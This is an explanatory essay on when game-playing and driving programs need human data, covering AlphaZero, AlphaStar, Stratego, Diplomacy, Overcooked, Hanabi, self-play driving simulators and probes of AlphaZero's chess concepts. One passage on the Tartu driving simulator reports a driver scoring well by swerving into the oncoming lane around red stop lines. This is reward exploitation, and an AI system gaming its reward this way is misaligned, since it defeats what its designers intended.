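Chess programmers disputed the conditions of the Stockfish match. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, sent chess.com a statement, which Pineta reposted as *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. He objected to the fixed limit of one minute per move, because Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and spend extra time on them. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) noted that most competitions give each player a total time for the whole game. Romstad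 added that the version was a year old and ran with more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested. Other critics complained that Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had already examined.

DeepMind answered with a longer match. chess24 reported that it had 1,000 games, with three hours per player and 15 more seconds for each move. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish had the settings it had used in a computer championship, including 32 gigabytes of memory for positions instead of one, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Counting draws as half, AlphaZero scored 57% of the points, down from 64% in the first match, and its Elo lead fell from about 100 points to about 50. The critics were probably right that the first match overstated AlphaZero's advantage, but AlphaZero still won under fairer conditions.

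Both matches show that a program can do without chess features that experts chose and tuned over decades. They don't isolate the effect of human example data, because Stockfish did not learn by imitating games. During self-play, AlphaZero also found the 12 most popular human openings, and beat Stockfish in matches that started from each of them. So in chess, as in Go, learning without human games first led to many of the ideas humans had already found.

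### StarCraft: a game where human data mattered

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players simultaneously gather resources, construct buildings and command armies while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which in 2019 reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked players. AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 human games from the top 22% of players, then a smaller set of wins by the very best. Imitation alone put it above 84% of players, roughly the level of the people it had copied. Reinforcement learning produced the rest of the improvement.

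Human data stayed in use during that second stage. AlphaStar received a penalty when its choices departed from those of the imitation network. In some games it also received a reward for following a build order, the sequence in which a particular human player had constructed the first 20 buildings and units. To measure what each use of human data contributed, Vinyals and colleagues removed them in turn, in shorter training runs on one map:

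| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human choices | 1,400 |
| The same, with the rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |
| The game's own "very easy" computer opponent | 418 |
| The game's own "elite" computer opponent | 603 |

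A player that never acts scores zero on this scale. AlphaStar trained without human data scored higher than that but well below the weakest computer opponent in the table. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points without a penalty for departing from human play, and 464 with it. Using the full set of human data added nearly 1,400 points over using none.

Discovering strategies by chance is much harder in StarCraft than in Go. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. At each step the program has about 10²⁶ possible choices, and it is rewarded only at the end of the game. Suppose a useful plan requires 20 specific decisions in a row, and an untrained program has a one in 100 chance of making each. It would complete the plan on average once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

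Training on reward can also steer a program away from a good plan before it has learned to carry it out. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that fights well with ground units. If it starts to build aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more games, so training pushes it back to ground units. Human games show that aircraft are worth building, and the penalty and rewards keep the program practising with them. Human data therefore widened the range of strategies that AlphaStar tried, whereas the probabilities AlphaGo learned from people concentrated its search on familiar moves.

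Other kinds of human help can replace example games. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, beat professionals in 2019 without learning from human games. But its designers rewarded it for many intermediate achievements, gave it fixed routines for some parts of the game, and simplified the rules. The AlphaStar experiment therefore shows that one method, with limited training, needed a great deal of human guidance, but not that every method would.

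### Generals.io without human games

Generals.io is a simpler strategy game on a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares. Each player has a base, called a general, and tries to capture the opponent's. Armies grow with time and territory. Players see only the squares next to their own, but a scoreboard shows everyone's total land and army. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent from random weights without human games. Its only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

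Training took seven days on four GPUs. The agent then played on the public ladder for two months, came first in all ten weekly standings, and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The second score is weaker evidence because luck matters more over only 50 games, but the agent also came first under every rating system the team tried.

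The program trained only against the current version of itself. Earlier researchers had considered this risky, because strategies can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a program may lose the ability to beat opponents it no longer plays. AlphaStar therefore practised against a league of nearly 900 saved players. In its tests on one map, plain self-play was almost as strong as a mix of self-play and games against past versions, at 1,519 Elo against 1,540. But plain self-play won only 46% of games against the past version that beat it most often, compared with 71% for the mixed method. Straka and colleagues found a partial remedy that needed little extra computation. At the end of training, they used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds, which was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest weights.

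The agent still had some human help. An untrained agent almost never captures a general 17 or more steps away, so the team first placed the two generals only two to six steps apart, then increased the distance each time the agent could beat a random player in at least 60% of games. The team also gave the network a memory of where it had seen enemy armies and a clock for the 50-turn cycle on which territory produces new troops.

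The team's previous agent, from 2025, had used much more. It first imitated expert games and then trained with added rewards for progress and a small population of opponents. It reached the top 25 on the ladder, and the new agent beat it 22–1. That result does not isolate the effect of the human games, because the new agent also had a different network and a far faster simulator. Straka and colleagues did not test the human games separately, but they did test the added rewards. Agents trained with those rewards led agents trained without them by 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48. The advantage seems to shrink with training, though the test ended before the gap closed.

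### Stratego without human games

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. A program can't just look ahead from the current position, because its opponent's pieces are hidden. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash ranked among the top three players on Gravon, an online platform, though the best people were still better. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who played against DeepNash, had never seen another program come close to its level, as Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

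*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that overcame that barrier by learning entirely from self-play. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, which could not adapt. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

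Ataraxos predicts the hidden pieces with a second network, trained on self-play games in which the true arrangement is known. To choose a move, it samples several likely arrangements, plays out its options in each, and shifts its choice towards the options that do best. The main advance was in training. When players have hidden information, the value of a bluff depends on how often one bluffs, so two copies that adjust to each other can keep changing their strategies without converging. To address this, Sokota and colleagues matched the size of each change in the program's behaviour to the strength of a term that keeps play varied, and reduced both as training went on.

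The training cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier industrial research on Stratego had spent millions on computation. Earlier self-play programs for Stratego therefore fell short because of their methods. In other games with hidden information, researchers had long assumed that algorithms built on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose ones, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*. The general methods raise the probability of choices that led to wins, and Straka and colleagues cite tests in which these methods, once carefully tuned, matched or beat the specialised algorithms.

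### Whether the need for human games was temporary

Long games, hidden information and a reward only at the end were among the reasons for using human data in StarCraft. Generals.io and Stratego combine all three, and both are evidence that these features alone do not make training on human games necessary.

StarCraft is also harder to learn from scratch because it offers about 10²⁶ choices of action, compared with fewer than 5,000 combinations of square and move on the largest Generals.io board. StarCraft players must also complete a long chain of buildings before some kinds of unit become available, which Generals.io doesn't require. Even in the simpler game, the agent needed easier starting positions to find its first wins. A comparable set of easier tasks might work for StarCraft, but someone would have to design it, and that would replace one human prior with another.

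Better methods and more computation have probably reduced the need for human games, but the evidence doesn't show that the need has disappeared in the hardest cases. The direct test would be to train a StarCraft program from scratch with current methods and compare it with one that starts from human games and trains for the same length of time.

### What the games share, and what winning leaves open

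All these games have exact rules that a computer can reproduce and that determine the winner. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded games of Generals.io in their simulator, and after every turn the owner and army of every square matched the real game. Practice is also fast, since one GPU can simulate over 40 million turns a second. In the two-player games, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a program can learn by playing copies of itself. Games with several players or partners can depend on human conventions that a program does not learn from self-play.

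Sokota and colleagues say their approach can be used elsewhere only if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Fields such as medicine and politics rarely have one, so even very strong play in games like Stratego is weak evidence that a program could do without human data in those fields.

As with AlphaZero, a win does not show whether a program has found new concepts or only applies familiar ones better. In a timed game, the program may also win just by making fewer mistakes. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, a limit meant to keep it from winning by speed. Generals.io allows every player one move per half-second, but only a program can consider each move with the same care for a whole game. Beating champions also doesn't prove that a program has every basic concept, since amateurs have defeated very strong Go programs by playing oddly.

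Straka and colleagues looked for familiar concepts inside their agent by examining its attention heads, the parts of the network that select which areas of the board it draws information from. Most had no clear meaning to a human observer, but one seemed to track where the enemy general might be. After the armies met but before the general was visible, this head focused on the correct 3 × 3 block of squares on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. When the general came into view, the figure rose to 94%. Human players also try to work out where the enemy general is, so the agent appears to have learned a familiar concept without human examples. The team did not establish whether the agent's moves depend on it.

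## Games in which human conventions are part of the task

Self-play works unusually well in two-player zero-sum games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a program can become hard for people to beat without knowing how they play. In games with partners, or with several rivals who can form alliances, a program can play perfectly with copies of itself and badly with everyone else.

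### Opponents and partners

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Write x* and y* for the two equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game, and u(x, y) for the first player's average result. Then, for every strategy y the opponent might use:

u(x*, y) ≥ u(x*, y*) = v

The number v is the value of the game, which is a draw if the game is balanced. The inequality holds because an opponent can't gain by leaving y*, and any loss to the opponent is a gain for the first player. A program that plays x* is therefore guaranteed at least v against any opponent, whatever their habits. Real programs only approximate x*, which is one reason amateurs could beat strong Go programs with odd play.

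Unlike an opponent's mistakes, a partner's mistakes lower the program's score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two tiny games. In the competitive game, the program chooses a branch that yields 3 points against best play and 7 if the opponent errs. In the cooperative game, it chooses a branch that would yield 8 points with a perfect partner, but the human partner errs and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

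Mistakes are only part of the problem, since a partner can also make a perfectly good choice that differs from the program's. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each keeps to their own left or their own right. They pass safely if they choose the same side and collide otherwise. Both receive the same payoff:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Program keeps left | +1 | −1 |
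| Program keeps right | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the program practises against copies of itself, and its random starting weights make it keep left 52% of the time. Keeping left then earns 0.52 − 0.48 = +0.04 on average, and keeping right earns −0.04, so training makes keeping left more common. This widens the difference. Once the program keeps left 90% of the time, keeping left earns +0.8 and keeping right earns −0.8. Eventually it always keeps left and scores +1, the highest possible score. If it had started at 48%, it would have ended up always keeping right, with the same score.

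Among people who drive on the right, the program that settled on the left collides every time and scores −1. More self-play would not help, because its practice score is already perfect. The payoff table favours neither side, so the program has to learn which side people use from the people themselves or from something they have made, such as a map or a traffic code.

### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must form alliances through their moves. A unit can support an attack by another unit, including another player's, but only if the support order names the exact move the attacker makes. Two allies who both know which province to attack will still fail if each expects the other to attack and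 only orders support.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA from scratch, without rewards for intermediate progress. DORA resembles AlphaZero, except that it looks one turn ahead and computes an approximate equilibrium among a small set of candidate orders. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so DORA also looks for new candidates by changing the orders of neighbouring units.

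The team first tested DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the huge number of choices but removes alliances. In 26 games against top players of this version, DORA scored 78% after a correction for luck. It was far from a perfect equilibrium, since a program trained to exploit it won about 90% of their games. Human players did not find those weaknesses, although they could practise against DORA as much as they liked.

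In the seven-player game, the team placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. A player's score is the square of its number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares, so equally good players average one-seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, one of the opponents, is an earlier program that combines learning from human games with a one-turn search.

| Single player | Six others | Single player's score |
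|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA's 11.0% is evidence of incompatible conventions and not just weaker play, because if SearchBot were simply the stronger player, it should have done well among DORAs, and it almost never did. The two training runs are even better evidence, because they used the same method and differed only in their random starting points. The program that started from human games learned by much the same method as DORA, though its human-trained network kept proposing the orders during practice. It played very well with SearchBot but did nearly as badly among DORAs as SearchBot did. So human games not only sped up learning but also determined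 which group of players the program could play with.

### Diplodocus and the penalty for leaving human play

Starting from human games does not keep a program compatible with people if later self-play is free to drift. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that without restraint, programs predicted human moves less and less accurately as training went on, including one that had started from human games. Their own program, Diplodocus, therefore has a penalty built into its objective. Each player i maximises:

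u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

πᵢ gives the probability of each of the player's actions, π₋ᵢ describes what the other players do, and u is the expected score. The anchor τᵢ is a network trained to imitate human games. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions a of πᵢ(a) · log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)). It is zero when πᵢ and τᵢ agree, and it becomes large when the program often takes actions that people almost never take. λ sets the weight given to D.

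If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best πᵢ(a) is proportional to τᵢ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ), where u(a) is the expected score of action a. Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10%. If the two are equally good, the program copies these proportions exactly. If the rarer action's expected score is five percentage points higher, the program chooses it 15% of the time when λ is 0.1, but 94% of the time when λ is 0.01. A small penalty can therefore settle ties in favour of human practice and still let the program abandon a habit that clearly lowers its score.

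When planning, Diplodocus draws λ for each player from between 0.0001 and 0.1 to account for both players who stay close to human habits and players who mostly pursue points. It usually sets λ to 0.0001 when choosing its own move. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, had a similar penalty, which mainly helped it discover strategies. In Diplomacy, the penalty also keeps the program's predictions of the other players realistic.

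The team organised a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people who did not know which player was the program. Four programs played 50 games each, and 62 people took part, from beginners to experts. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The fourth program, trained to do as well as possible against an imitation of human play, averaged 23% and ranked sixth.

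These averages are uncertain by about four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. DORA's 13% is close to the average for seven players, so its foreign conventions made it mediocre among people but not helpless. Three experts judged the programs' games without knowing which program was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

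### Overcooked and the case for varied partners

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with rivalry. Carroll and colleagues studied pure cooperation in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it on a dish to a counter, which earns both players 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks block each other and others in which they must agree on who does what.

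For each kitchen, the team recorded about 16 games between people and trained a network to imitate the players. One program learned by playing with this network. Two others learned without human data, the first by self-play and the second in a population of programs. The team then recruited 60 people online. Each person played in every kitchen with only one of the three programs.

The program that had practised with the imitation scored significantly higher overall. It was ahead in three of the settings and about level with the better of its two rivals in the rest. The self-play programs seemed to fail as in the driving example. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually moved in only one direction for a given part of the job, and they kept colliding with people who came the other way until the person gave up. In a kitchen with two pots, the program had settled on one during self-play, so it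 waited there for soup while its partner filled the other.

The gap was smaller with real people than in tests with a simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned how the self-play programs behaved and worked around them, which the simulated person could not do. A program can therefore seem better at coordinating than it is because people adapt to it.

The benefit may not have come from human data as such. People are less predictable than a copy of the program, and practice with any unpredictable partner might have helped. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but they allowed that training across many more situations might recover most of the loss, and later work supports that second point. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a program that practised with partners following deliberately different conventions. In a trial with 25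 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the program scored higher on average than an expert human partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a program trained in varied kitchens as well as with varied partners. It did better than earlier methods in tests that included 73 people.

A program can thus do without examples of a convention if it has encountered enough alternatives to recognise the one in use. This approach suits Overcooked because a kitchen has only a few routes and a partner's first steps show which one they prefer. It is less suited to driving, where waiting to see which side an oncoming car chooses may leave too little time to avoid a collision.

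### Hanabi and the limits of avoiding conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They score up to 25 points by playing the cards of each colour in order, and lose a life for each card played out of order. They can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about the colours or numbers of a partner's cards. Good players use hints to convey more than their literal content, which works only if the partner interprets them the same way.

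Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 programs with a leading self-play method. The programs averaged 23.97, close to perfect, when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, the first program hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card".

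Other-play changes the training so that a program can't rely on arbitrary signals of this kind. Standard self-play looks for the strategies that maximise J(π¹, π²), the score the two players achieve together. Other-play maximises:

average over all φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Each φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so during training the cards one player sees as red may appear blue to the other. The players therefore can't rely on a secret meaning for "red", but a hint taken literally still helps.

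In a game with ten levers, two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Programs trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two trained separately match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Programs trained by other-play choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that strangers can single out, and reliably earn 0.9.

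However, other-play can't determine which side of the road a driver should use. Swapping left and right leaves the driving game unchanged, so under other-play the program meets a partner with its own habits half the time and one with the mirror image the other half. If it keeps left with probability p, it scores (2p − 1)² with the first and −(2p − 1)² with the second, so its average is zero for any p. If the program could also stop and let the other car pass for a guaranteed payoff of 0.2, it would do that under other-play. The method can reduce a program's dependence on a convention, but it can't identify which convention people use.

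In Hanabi, other-play raised the score between separately trained programs from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the programs also learned to predict whether each of their cards was playable. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an other-play program and one with a leading self-play program. People averaged 15.75 with the other-play program and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 and 85% with the self-play program. The other-play program had seen no human games, so a good part of what makes a partner usable is general caution about arbitrary signals.

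The self-play program in this trial had scored 20.99 when paired with programs that differed from it only in their random starting points. Programs of the same design can evidently develop the same conventions without those conventions being ones people share, so a high score between separately trained programs is weak evidence that a program will play well with people.

### Driving without human examples

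In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a strong driver without any recordings of people, even though driving looks like the clearest case of a task that requires human conventions. In their simulator, Gigaflow, up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share a map, and copies of one network control them all. The network covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days. It then beat the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks, two of which use scenes recorded from real traffic. In simulated traffic made up of its own copies, all set to drive safely, it averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents.

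The paper calls the reward "minimalistic" and stresses that the driver never saw human data. But people had put many traffic rules into the reward and the map:

| Behaviour | Source in Gigaflow |
|---|---|
| Driving in the lane's direction | Reward for alignment; the map gives each lane's direction |
| Keeping to the middle of the lane | Reward |
| Stopping at red lights and stop signs | Penalty for running them |
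| Smooth driving | Penalty for strong acceleration and jerk |
| Knowing the speed limit | Part of the driver's input |
| Taking turns when lanes merge, handling unmarked junctions | No listed reward term; apparently learned from avoiding collisions and reaching goals |

People thus specified which side of the road to drive on, among other things. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also trained on mirrored maps, which turn right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the driver could learn to follow whichever direction the lanes indicate. Gigaflow shows that a driver can learn without human examples if people write down the main conventions, and that some courtesies then follow from every driver's goal of arriving without damage.

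In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to replicate Gigaflow with smaller networks on a map of Tartu in Estonia, using similar rewards but no penalty at stop lines. They note that the Gigaflow paper makes conflicting claims about its own reward at stop lines. They reviewed 117 stop-sign violations by their driver. In 62% of them, no other vehicle was relevant. In 24%, the driver stopped to give way, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and caused danger. Self-play mostly taught the driver to give way, because collisions are bad for both vehicles, but did not teach it to stop at an empty junction.

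Written rules can also have gaps. The Tartu simulator penalised crossing a red stop line, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the driver sometimes swung into the oncoming lane and went around it. This is reward exploitation, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. It accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the others occurred because the training rules differed from the benchmark's.

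Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, left traffic rules out of the reward. Their driver earned +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They note that a program trained with such a reward may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They then added a penalty, similar to the one in Diplodocus, for departing from a network that imitated a small amount of human driving. They tested each driver in 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

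| Training | Human driving used | Collisions the driver caused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation, refined in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% |

The benefit levelled off after about half an hour. The program had already learned to drive through self-play, so it needed the human data only to learn which style to use. With the penalty it drove more slowly, left larger gaps and gave way at junctions, and the share of its collisions above 15 miles an hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. However, it left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%. Recorded drivers can't react, so the test shows whether a program fits into human traffic but not how people would respond to it.

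Other recent papers differ on whether to anchor self-play to human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and anchors training to a large model of human driving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports leading benchmark results for a driver that works from camera images and never learned to copy human driving, though the pedestrians and cyclists it met in training followed recorded human paths.

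### When a human habit is an error

A simple test distinguishes these results from AlphaGo's 37th move, which seems to conflict with them because it succeeded by departing from a human habit. Let u(a, b) be the payoff to someone who does a while everyone else does b, h the human habit, and d some alternative.

- The habit is an error if u(d, h) > u(h, h). Someone who abandons it gains even though everyone else keeps it.
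- The habit is a convention if u(d, h) < u(h, h) although u(d, d) is at least as high as u(h, h). The alternative would work just as well if everyone adopted it, but whoever adopts it alone loses.

Avoiding the fifth-line shoulder hit was an error in that position, because AlphaGo profited from the move against an opponent who shared the usual view. Driving on the right, by contrast, is a convention. Two drivers each score +1 if they keep to the same side and −1 if they don't, so either side works as long as both choose it. Where everyone else drives on the right, their habit is a fact about the world, and a program that ignores it is missing information rather than escaping a human limitation.

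Some conventions are worse than an available alternative. If the private signals of self-play programs allow higher scores in Hanabi than human conventions do, a group of human players might gain by learning those signals together, but no player would gain by using them alone. The ceiling argument is partly right here, since a program that always follows human practice will never lead anyone to the better convention. Conventions can also change, as when Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in 1967, and a program that treats them as permanent will then be wrong.

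Whether stopping at an empty junction counts as an error depends on what the payoff includes. In the Tartu simulator it counts as an error because it only wastes time. On a real road, stopping also guards against hitting a cyclist the driver has failed to see. Whether a program should follow a norm that brings it no benefit is a question about its goals.

Self-play alone can't be used to apply the test, because it measures only u(d, d), the result when every player acts as the program does. Both conditions depend on u(d, h), the program's result among people who have not adopted its way of acting. In two-player zero-sum games this does no harm, because the program is guaranteed at least v. In other settings, someone has to supply h, either as written rules, as half an hour of recorded driving, or by letting the program interact with people and adapt.

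## Which concepts self-taught networks have and which they lack

Researchers cannot tell from game results which concepts a program uses, so they have looked for those concepts in the networks' internal activity. They have also searched for positions where a program that normally beats every human makes a mistake a beginner could avoid.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A network processes a position in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to one layer's activations in order to estimate a human concept, while the network itself stays unchanged. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed a network with 20 layers of 16,384 activations each. For concepts that come in degrees, their probes have the form

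g = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations in a layer, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. To build a probe for king safety, the team took 100,000 positions from human games and the king-safety score that the 2016 version of Stockfish gives each one. They then adjusted w and b to bring g close to those scores. A penalty on the weights forces most of them to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the layer.

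The team tested each probe on 30,000 other positions, using the measure

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true score of a position and c̄ is the average score. Suppose four positions have true scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the probe estimates 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the average add up to 5, so r² is 0.9. A probe that always guessed the average would get 0.

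A high score means little without a comparison, because some concepts are easy to read from the board. For example, a probe can count each side's pieces from the network's input alone. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted the same kind of probe to the input, and also fitted probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept. If a concept is easier to read from a layer than from the input, the network has made information more accessible without adding any, since it computes everything from the input.

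Even then, a successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept. The probe may have detected something that only tends to accompany the concept, or the network may ignore what the probe detects. To test whether the network uses the concept, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether its moves change as expected. McGrath and colleagues did not do this, and they warn that such changes could push a network into states that never occur in play, where its output may be meaningless.

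A probe's failure to find a concept proves even less than its success. The information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or spread over more activations than the penalty allows. The concept may also be poorly defined. Programmers wrote the formula for Stockfish's king-safety score, and a network with a better measure of king safety would produce different scores. A probe also needs a concept that someone has already defined, so probing alone can't discover a concept with no human counterpart. Other methods start from the network instead of a predefined concept, and researchers have used some of them to look for ideas worth teaching to chess players.

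### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for the components of Stockfish's evaluation and for 116 other concepts, such as pins and forks, at every layer and at many points during a million training steps. Although AlphaZero was trained without human games, many of these concepts became detectable by the probes. The most surprising was Stockfish's overall score, which combines all its hand-built features. Halfway through the network, the probe's r² for this score exceeded 0.75 from 64,000 steps onwards.

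The team also fitted a formula that uses a few human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning. The formula's weights show which concepts best matched that estimate at each stage.

| Training steps | Development |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | The value of pieces comes to dominate the estimate of who is winning |
| About 32,000 | Many concepts start to become readable; king safety, threats and mobility begin to matter for the estimate |
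| 25,000–60,000 | Standard opening moves replace nearly random ones |
| About 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces approach those in chess textbooks |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions from the games alone. Before seeing the other results, he studied random samples of games between earlier and later versions. He thought the version at 16,000 steps lost because it misjudged the value of pieces, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His agreement with the formula matters because a probe alone can't connect a concept to behaviour.

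He also suspected that AlphaZero learned short-term tactics before long-term planning. The team tested this by starting games from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained about 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones, a difference too small to give the idea much support.

An opponent's threat of checkmate on the next move became steadily easier to read from layer to layer, so the network apparently performs a little lookahead before the tree search begins. In well-trained networks, threats in general and differences in material were easiest to read in an early layer and became much harder to read later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these are intermediate results, which the network uses and then discards or stores in a more complicated form.

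Some concepts never became readable, especially ones involving pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The penalty on weights may explain this, because pawns are numerous and information about them is spread over the board.

The team examined the positions in which the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such a capture, because its search will play out the exchange before applying the formula. AlphaZero's network has to account for more by itself. These errors therefore reflected a difference in how the two programs divide work between search and evaluation, and they involved an idea that every chess player knows.

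### AlphaZero's openings and five centuries of human play

Human players arrived at modern chess openings by widening their range of first moves, while AlphaZero got there by narrowing its range. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves in bits, using −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is the share of each move. N equally common moves give log₂ N bits, so an untrained network that treats White's 20 legal first moves alike scores 4.32 bits.

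In the 135 available games from before 1800, White nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares. The variety of first moves was 0.33 bits, equivalent to 1.3 equally common moves. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits, or 3.7 moves. In three training runs, AlphaZero's variety fell from 20 moves to the equivalent of about seven or eight. Some of that remaining variety comes from noise in the search, which keeps some probability on every move.

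AlphaZero's training runs settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, an old opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move. In two of four runs, AlphaZero came to answer about 90% of the time with the Berlin Defence, a knight move that most human players underrated until Kramnik made it fashionable. In the other two, it chose the traditional pawn move nearly as often. Theory now rates the two replies about equally, so chance early in training could decide between them. The concepts were more stable than the moves, since probes of a second training run found that they developed in nearly the same way.

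### A chess network with less readable later layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, came to a more pessimistic conclusion about a different network, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 270 million weights and 18 layers. They used probes to distinguish positions that illustrate a strategic idea from positions that do not. The six ideas included control of the centre and knight outposts, which are secure squares for a knight deep in the opponent's half. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. If half the positions contain the idea, guessing gives 50%. Lomasov and colleagues infer that the network's thinking becomes "alien" as it approaches its choice of move.

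This network did not learn by self-play. Ruoss and colleagues, who built it for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), took positions from ten million games between people on Lichess, had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate the possible moves, and trained the network to predict those evaluations. A lack of human data therefore can't fully explain what happens in the later layers.

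The decline may also have a less dramatic explanation, which is that the last layers of both networks have to produce an output. Once control of the centre has contributed to the evaluation of a move, later layers don't have to keep it in readable form. Threats and material were also easiest to find in AlphaZero's early layers.

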